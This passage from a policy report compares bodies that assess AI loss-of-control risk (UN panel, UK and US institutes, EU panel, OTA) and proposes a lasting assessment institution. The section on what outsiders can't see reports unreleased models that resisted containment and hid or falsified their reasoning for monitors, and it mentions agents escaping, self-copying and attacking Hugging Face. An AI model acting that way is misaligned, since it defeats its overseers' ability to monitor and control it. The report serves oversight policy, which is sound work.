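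The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio leads both. Two of his senior advisers on the report's second edition, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit on the panel, and the panel's preliminary report cites the *International AI Safety Report* repeatedly. If both warn about loss of control, a minister should give the second warning some additional weight, but clearly less than if it came from an independent body.

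### Guterres's call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

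Guterres suggested that countries might start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council to use the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue for this work. He also wanted common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and accountability for the companies (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

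Neither institution suits the task very well yet. The panel is not allowed to consider military uses of AI, although Guterres named AI on the battlefield first among his three concerns about peace and security. The Dialogue is a forum for discussing rules and was not meant to produce a treaty, GDN Online reported. Its 2027 co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings", and the meeting will again last at most two days. Guterres's term ends this month, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

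The United States is the largest obstacle. It has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, by the panel's figures. In September, President Trump and several technology executives agreed to rely mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Other countries could still agree on common tests, but American companies would probably take them only if those countries made the tests a condition of doing business there.

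### Britain

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, under another name, as part of its technology department. Ministers didn't need an act of Parliament to create it, and companies have agreed to give it models to test. Its remit includes radical scenarios, since its recent work covers the automation of AI research and the hacking skills that could help an agent escape. It publishes often, but no law obliges ministers to respond to its findings.

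Officials use a separate process, the National Security Risk Assessment, to rank possible emergencies by likelihood and impact. The public National Risk Register draws on it. Besides its two-year limit on emerging risks, the assessment leaves out those with an annual likelihood below one in 100,000, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

The likelihood rule may not exclude an existential catastrophe from AI, even on sceptics' estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, the median sceptic put the chance of one by 2100 at 0.12%. Spread evenly over 77 years, that is about one in 64,000 a year, which is above the official minimum. The worried experts' estimate of 20% comes to about one in 385 a year. But sceptics would presumably place most of the danger late in the century, so for them the two-year limit, rather than the likelihood rule, excludes the scenario.

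The assessment also classifies AI as a chronic driver of other risks rather than an acute emergency. That classification fits passive loss of control, but not an agent running on machines that nobody can shut down, which would need a response within hours. The technology department keeps loss-of-control scenarios on its own register, so officials who plan for national emergencies may be using a different list from the people who follow AI most closely.

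Britain can also prepare for scenarios missing from the main list by testing its ability to respond. In 2026 the government tested all 23 of its national response capabilities and for the first time asked a "red team" to challenge the results. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to apply this kind of test to AI crises. An assessor could ask who would detect a model that had copied itself to rented servers, and what legal power they would need to stop it.

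### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. His examples did not include loss of control, though some tests of hacking ability are relevant to it. The centre has relied on voluntary agreements for access to models. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to provide major new models before and after their public release. Its published work includes a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

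The government can also get access by asking companies to delay a release. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, it limited a preview to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), also reports that the government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models over concerns about their cyber capabilities.

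Outsiders know little about the standards behind these decisions. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI but did not release it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test of bomb-making or hacking could help an attacker. But if the whole framework is secret, nobody outside can check whether officials applied the same standard to two companies or changed it between models.

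The Pentagon has the US mandate most closely related to radical AI scenarios. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must examine where advanced AI is heading, including towards AGI, follow what rival countries are doing, and propose how the military should adopt and oversee such systems. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee expires at the end of 2027.

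The law is unusual in naming AGI and setting a deadline. But it requires only one report, so the committee won't have to revisit its estimates and explain what it got wrong. The report is also about the armed forces, so it leaves out unemployment and most civilian uses of AI.

### The European Union and Finland

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert". The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it or withdraw it from the market. These powers took effect in August 2026.

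The panel's remit covers loss of control, since the act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves and problems in keeping AI aligned with human intent. The panel's alert is also the closest thing in law to a trigger for an early review. Unlike the triggers that RAND researchers proposed, it doesn't require anyone to set a number in advance. Experts can respond to something unexpected, such as AI agents leaving one another messages, but they have to agree that it is serious enough. The Commission can then choose whether to act on the alert.

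The powers apply to models on the EU market. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, could develop a dangerous system before European officials had a clear right to examine it.

Finland offers an older model of regular foresight that isn't specific to AI. Its parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Once in each parliamentary term, the government has to submit a report on the long-term future, and the committee, whose members come from several parties, prepares Parliament's reply. No body that specialises in AI has a comparable arrangement.

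The Finnish schedule follows the four-year parliamentary term, which is much too slow for AI. The committee's members are also politicians with no laboratory for testing models. They could consider an intelligence explosion or mass unemployment, but they would depend on other people's evidence.

### Has an assessment changed a decision?

The clearest documented case concerns biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before releasing them because the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 that May. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the stricter protections, but its written policy already described them, so staff didn't have to devise a response quickly.

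This is good evidence that an assessment can matter even when the result is uncertain. It is weaker evidence about public bodies, because the companies ran the tests, interpreted the results and chose the safeguards, and each could have changed its policy.

The American restrictions of 2026 are a weaker case. The government changed when and to whom OpenAI released GPT-5.6, but only to make time for an assessment, and the public account doesn't make clear whether the result changed anything. The earlier directive to Anthropic came from a worry about cyber capabilities, so some judgement about the models must have preceded it, but nobody can tell how much that judgement contributed without the underlying evaluation.

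There is no comparable known case of a scheduled review of loss of control changing a government's decision. The nearest candidate is Britain's £115 million for AI biosecurity and incident response, but the summer's incidents probably did more to prompt that funding than any scheduled review.

### How the bodies compare

| Body | Legal basis | Schedule and output | Does it cover radical scenarios? | Can it see unreleased models? | Does anyone have to respond? |
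|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Request from a 2023 summit | Yearly, with updates; two editions so far | Yes | No | No |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | Yearly, with briefs; a preliminary report and a brief on loss of control | Yes, except military AI | No | No, but it presents its report to governments |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision | Frequent test results and analyses | Yes | Yes, by agreement | No |
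| UK National Security Risk Assessment | Government process | Continuing review; a public register | AI as a chronic risk | Not itself | Departments plan for the listed risks |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department decision | Evaluations of particular models | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes, by agreement | No |
| Pentagon AI Futures Steering Committee | Act of Congress | One report, due by 31 January 2027 | Yes, for the military | Unclear | Congress receives the report |
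| EU scientific panel | AI Act | Advice, and alerts when needed | Yes | Through the Commission | The Commission may act |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Parliament | One reply each parliamentary term | It can | No | Parliament replies to the government |

None of these bodies has both guaranteed access to unreleased models and a duty to publish its findings. The two international bodies publish their conclusions but rely on evidence that others release. American officials can examine models before release but keep their framework secret. The AI Security Institute comes closest, but it would lose much of its value if companies stopped cooperating.

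Neither the international nor the national bodies fully cover military AI. The UN panel is not allowed to study it, and the Pentagon committee works for one of the countries competing to build it. Two armed forces might each conclude that their own systems are under control without anyone assessing how those systems would interact.

It is also hard to check how accurate these assessments are. The UN panel declined to estimate the likelihood of a severe loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues report other people's forecasts rather than their own. Caution is understandable when experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, but readers in 2031 will find these documents as hard to judge as the "low likelihood" of 2009 is now.

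Two of the bodies may not last that long. The UN panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. But the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel in the session that opens in September 2027. The Pentagon committee expires in December 2027.

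## What a lasting institution would need

Governments have previously set up bodies to study future technology. Congress stopped funding the best-known American one after 23 years, and a parliamentary committee found that a British one mostly heard from its own officials. Their histories suggest what a law should contain to help a body that reassesses radical AI scenarios survive a change of government and have some effect.

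### How Congress closed its own adviser

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Until then, members of Congress had relied heavily on the president's agencies for expert advice about programmes those agencies wanted to run. In the debate over creating OTA, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. By 1995 it had a budget of $21.3 million and a limit of 143 employees, and it also used many contractors.

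A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set OTA's policies. It chose the director for a term of up to six years and could demand documents and witnesses by majority vote. Because the parties had equal numbers, a majority needed at least one vote from each.

These rules didn't save OTA. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, during a drive to shrink the government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw its funding, praised its "good, solid professionals" but said other agencies could do the same work. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it still exists in law, but has no staff or budget.

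The main argument for closing OTA was that it duplicated work done elsewhere, but members of Congress had complained about OTA for years. Its studies could take 18 months or more, and some came out after Congress had made its decision. Many Republicans also thought OTA was biased. Democrats had dominated Congress for most of its life, and splitting its board evenly between the parties did not remove the suspicion.

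The worst dispute was over President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan and disclosing highly sensitive information. OTA's director asked three analysts to review OTA's study of the plan. They commended it, but Heritage described all three as unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman, later said OTA had simply reported that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. He may well have been right, but a reviewer trusted by the plan's supporters would have made the study harder to dismiss.

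Other agencies only partly filled the gap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, less than one a year. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive OTA, but the final budget included no money for it. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats supported a request for the same amount, as Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported. In 2019, $6 million would have paid for about 26 people at OTA's old cost per employee, adjusted for inflation.

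Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, have reintroduced a bill to bring OTA back, according to MeriTalk. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make GAO's technology office permanent and expand its horizon scanning. The commission has also drafted a bill for a congressional science adviser, a position the National Academy of Public Administration recommended in 2019.

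A law therefore does little to protect an institution if legislators can let its funding lapse in an annual budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June that would put the federal AI standards centre into law. That would make the centre harder for the executive branch to abolish, but OTA was also established by law and still lost its funding. A new body would also need several years' funding at once, supporters in both parties, and a task that no other agency performs.

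A lasting institution would also need more freedom to start its own work than OTA had. OTA could begin an assessment only if its board or a committee chair asked for one, or if its director consulted the board first. These rules kept its work relevant to Congress, but they required nobody to ask the same question again the next year.

### Why advice at the centre of government went unused

The British government tried putting foresight close to the people in charge. After the official Day Review in 2012, it created a horizon-scanning hub in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. It launched a new programme the following July.

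Members of Parliament then examined how well the government had carried out the review. UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014) reports that they found "substantial weaknesses", little transparency and too few views from outside government. In Chambers's *Select committee attacks ‘flawed’ horizon-scanning programme* (2014), Andrew Miller, who chaired the committee, complained that the new groups consisted entirely of civil servants. The hub was also separate from the government's established Foresight unit, according to Science Policy UK's *Inquiry on Government Horizon Scanning*, and officials used terms such as "horizon scanning" and "futures analysis" interchangeably.

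The MPs blamed these problems on poor planning and a lack of clear ministerial oversight. Distance from ministers can't explain them, because few advisers work closer to ministers than the Cabinet Office does. If no minister is responsible for responding to a scan, officials can produce it on time every year without anyone using it to make a decision. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that governments rarely build forecasts into their plans unless senior officials direct the work.

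The recipients also need time to read the institution's reports. Congressional committees lost 38% of their staff between 1981 and 2015, according to figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. A 300-page report is unlikely to have much effect on an office with one overworked technology adviser.

Britain already has a useful convention that the government should answer a select committee's report within about two months, though it took 11 weeks to answer the one on horizon scanning. In that reply, *Horizon Scanning* (2014), the government welcomed the challenge and said it wanted to work better with outside experts. A duty to reply can produce polite answers like this one, so a law should specify what counts as a reply. For each finding, the responsible minister could state whether the government accepts it, what it will do and by when, and how much it will spend. If the government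 plans to do nothing, the minister should explain why.

### What outsiders can't see

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all.

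Worried employees who talk to a journalist aren't a random sample of staff, and an outsider can't check what they said about the tests. But some evidence for the gap is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

An outside body that tests only public models could badly misjudge how much time is left. Suppose the unreleased models are six months ahead. On METR's trend, their time horizon would already be about 86 hours, compared with 27 for the public models. The outside body would expect to wait almost six months for an 80-hour trigger that the unreleased models had already passed.

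It would also miss failed attempts at containment, changes in how honestly models explain their reasoning, and the share of research that AI does inside a company. If companies stopped releasing their best models, tests tied to a public release would never cover those models, even though, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Governments have several ways to get this information:

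| Arrangement | What assessors would get | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Incidents and test results that the company has recorded | Anything the company overlooked or classified as minor |
| Auditors hired by the company | Tests of the models that the contract covers | Other models, and problems an auditor is reluctant to report to a client |
| Government evaluators inside the company | Direct tests before the company uses a model itself | Abilities that a model hides during tests |
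| Secure sharing | Comparable records from several companies | Activity on machines outside the arrangement |

Reporting duties would take the fewest resources of anything a lasting institution needs. The outline of the SAFE AI Act includes them, along with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But a company can't report deception that its staff haven't noticed.

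The White House has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to letting companies choose their evaluators and proposes an independent clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing the next contract over an unwelcome finding.

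The draft text of the SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other bills before Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both of these bills would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

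Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with an intelligence explosion. The federal AI centre could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would not start for 18 months. At the current pace, time horizons would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to about 860 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. A legislator who wanted embedded evaluators sooner could have that part take effect first.

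Under secure sharing, companies would keep their records, and approved assessors would examine them in a protected facility and take away only the results. Sarma and colleagues want companies to make sharing possible by measuring the automation of AI research in a standard way. They expect each company to hesitate to go first, because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators. Bollinger and colleagues would include cloud providers, which mostly don't monitor their traffic for signs of escaped agents.

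Any arrangement should center on evaluators inside the company, since only they could test a model before staff start relying on it. Secure information sharing would let the body compare companies. Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may start to think like its employees, so the body should move them between companies and restrict them from taking jobs at those companies soon afterwards.

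### How membership can settle the verdict

Whoever chooses a panel's members can decide its forecast before anyone looks at the evidence. For example, an 11-person panel could be drawn from the sceptics and worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, with each member giving their own side's final median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. With six sceptics, the panel's median would be 0.12%. Replacing one sceptic with a worried expert would raise it to 20%.

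The average would be more stable, at about 9% with six sceptics and 11% with five, but nobody on the panel believes either number. The panel should publish both groups' estimates with their reasons. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers learn more from structured disagreement than from consensus, provided they can tell whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. Sarma and colleagues would also include people outside the usual group of experts, such as historians of technology and cognitive scientists.

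Funding can influence who sits on the panel. AI companies have the most money and many of the experts, but they also have a direct interest in its conclusions. Bollinger and colleagues think steady funding from outside the industry is the most effective structural change available, and that philanthropists could pay for a start now. But a donor can bias the panel without interfering in its work, by supporting only researchers who are already worried about loss of control or only those who think the subject is hype. A mostly public budget, with a limit on each private donor's share, would reduce both kinds of bias.

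Public money brings political pressure. The American AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' version of the same Associated Press story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), adds that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A president may have good reasons to want the information quickly, but if the centre publishes nothing, nobody else can tell whether the White House is changing its conclusions.

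Companies also try to influence the rules. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Legislators should listen to companies, which know their systems best, but shouldn't let them choose who assesses those systems.

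Several rules would make a biased verdict less likely, or at least easier to spot:

- Legislators from both parties nominate panel members, and the panel includes people who have publicly disagreed about AI risk.
- Any member can publish a dissent in the same document as the main findings.
- An appointed critic argues against each draft, and the members most likely to reject the draft choose that critic.
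- Each annual report begins with the body's past errors, and outsiders do the scoring.

The rule about choosing the critic comes from the missile-defence dispute, in which OTA's director picked the reviewers. These rules have drawbacks, because a report with three dissents is easier for a minister to ignore, and some members may dissent mainly to attract attention. It would help to limit each dissent to a short length and to require dissenters to state what evidence would change their minds.

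### Harm the body could cause

A body with good access would collect information that could help an attacker, such as the weaknesses in a company's containment. The law governing OTA allowed it to publish its findings but let its board withhold some, including for national security reasons. The new body could release its conclusions and keep the technical details secret. It should also publish how many findings it has withheld, so that legislators can ask about a sudden increase.

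The body would be a target for criminals, foreign governments and possibly AI systems. If it kept secret tests, it would hold the kind of information the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently looking for. It should store the test answers offline and leave the models on the companies' own machines, so that a break-in wouldn't give anyone a copy of the most capable systems.

The institution's reports could also encourage a race. If it announced that one company's unreleased model was six months ahead, competitors and foreign governments might speed up. It could instead publish ranges for the whole industry and give company-level figures only to the officials who need them. Publishing nothing could also make the race worse, because companies might overestimate their rivals' progress.

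An official body can also make weak evidence look strong. If it repeated anonymous employees' claims about unreleased models, newspapers might report that the government had confirmed them. It should instead use such claims to decide what to inspect. When it reports a finding, it should state next to it how strong the evidence is, including in the summary, which is all many readers will see.

### Is the IPCC a good model?

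People who want an international body for AI often mention the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It has persuaded governments with very different interests to accept a common account of the science. Its authors have to respond to outside reviewers' comments, and the panel publishes both the comments and the responses. An AI body could copy this review process directly.

The IPCC completed its fifth assessment in 2014 and its sixth in 2023, which is far too slow a schedule for AI. It publishes special reports in between, but these also take years. An AI assessment on that schedule would have been published before modern language models existed and not updated until the year GPT-4 was released.

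The IPCC also relies on published research. This works because climate scientists can measure sea temperatures without relying on oil companies for data, but much of the best evidence about advanced AI belongs to a few companies. Line-by-line approval by governments would be another problem. The United States voted against the membership of the UN's AI panel, so it would be unlikely to agree to every sentence of a report about American companies.

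Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body organised as a federation. It could begin with public sources and get confidential data through national AI safety institutes. But it would depend on what governments chose to share, and the American government would have most of the important data. A national body with legal access to such data is therefore more urgent than an international one, and several countries could later combine their findings.

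### A specification for legislators

The following provisions are written for the United States, where most of the leading companies are, but other countries could adapt them.

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Reassess an intelligence explosion, loss of control, extinction and sudden economic transformation, including favourable outcomes, with the same core questions each time. Advise, but don't regulate |
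| Schedule | A full report every year, a short update every three months, and an early review within two weeks of a trigger |
| Governance | A board with equal numbers from both parties and both chambers; a director with a single six-year term; a right for the minority party to request work |
| Money | Six years of funding at once, mostly public, with no money from AI companies |
| Staff | About 100, including engineers who can test models |
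| Access | Evaluators inside companies before internal use of a new model, the power to demand records, and protection for employees who report problems |
| Reply | A written answer from a named cabinet secretary within 60 days, followed by a public hearing if the answer is late or incomplete |
| Record | All past forecasts, dissents and errors stay public |
| Closure | An outside review in the fifth year, then a vote on whether to continue |

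The body shouldn't regulate, because an agency that has approved a model has a reason to play down later evidence against it. The SAFE AI Act would give testing and some rule-making to one centre. If Congress passes the Act, a separate assessor could check the centre's judgements as well as the companies'.

The staff figure is based on OTA's limit of 143 employees and on GAO's 2019 plan to expand its technology team from 49 people to between 100 and 140. OTA's last full budget was $33.4 million in 2019 dollars, or about $234,000 per employee, including contractors and other costs. At that rate, 100 people would cost about $23 million in 2019 dollars and roughly $30 million today. But the law barred OTA from running laboratories, and OTA didn't have to compete with AI companies for engineers. A legislator might therefore reasonably allow $60 million and check the estimate after the first year.

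The closure review should assess whether the body has changed any identifiable decision, including a decision to spend less. It should also assess whether the body's forecasts were better than a simple extrapolation of past trends, and whether another agency with the same access now does the same work. If the body has changed no decisions and its forecasts are no better than extrapolation, Congress should close it. The absence of a catastrophe would not be a sufficient reason to close it, because a useful body could spend decades monitoring for a catastrophe that never happens.

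If AI progress stalled for several years, Congress could cut the body to a dozen people and one review a year. That would preserve its record and legal access at little cost, and expanding a small team would be much easier than starting again. OTA, for example, has had no staff for 31 years even though the law establishing it is still valid.
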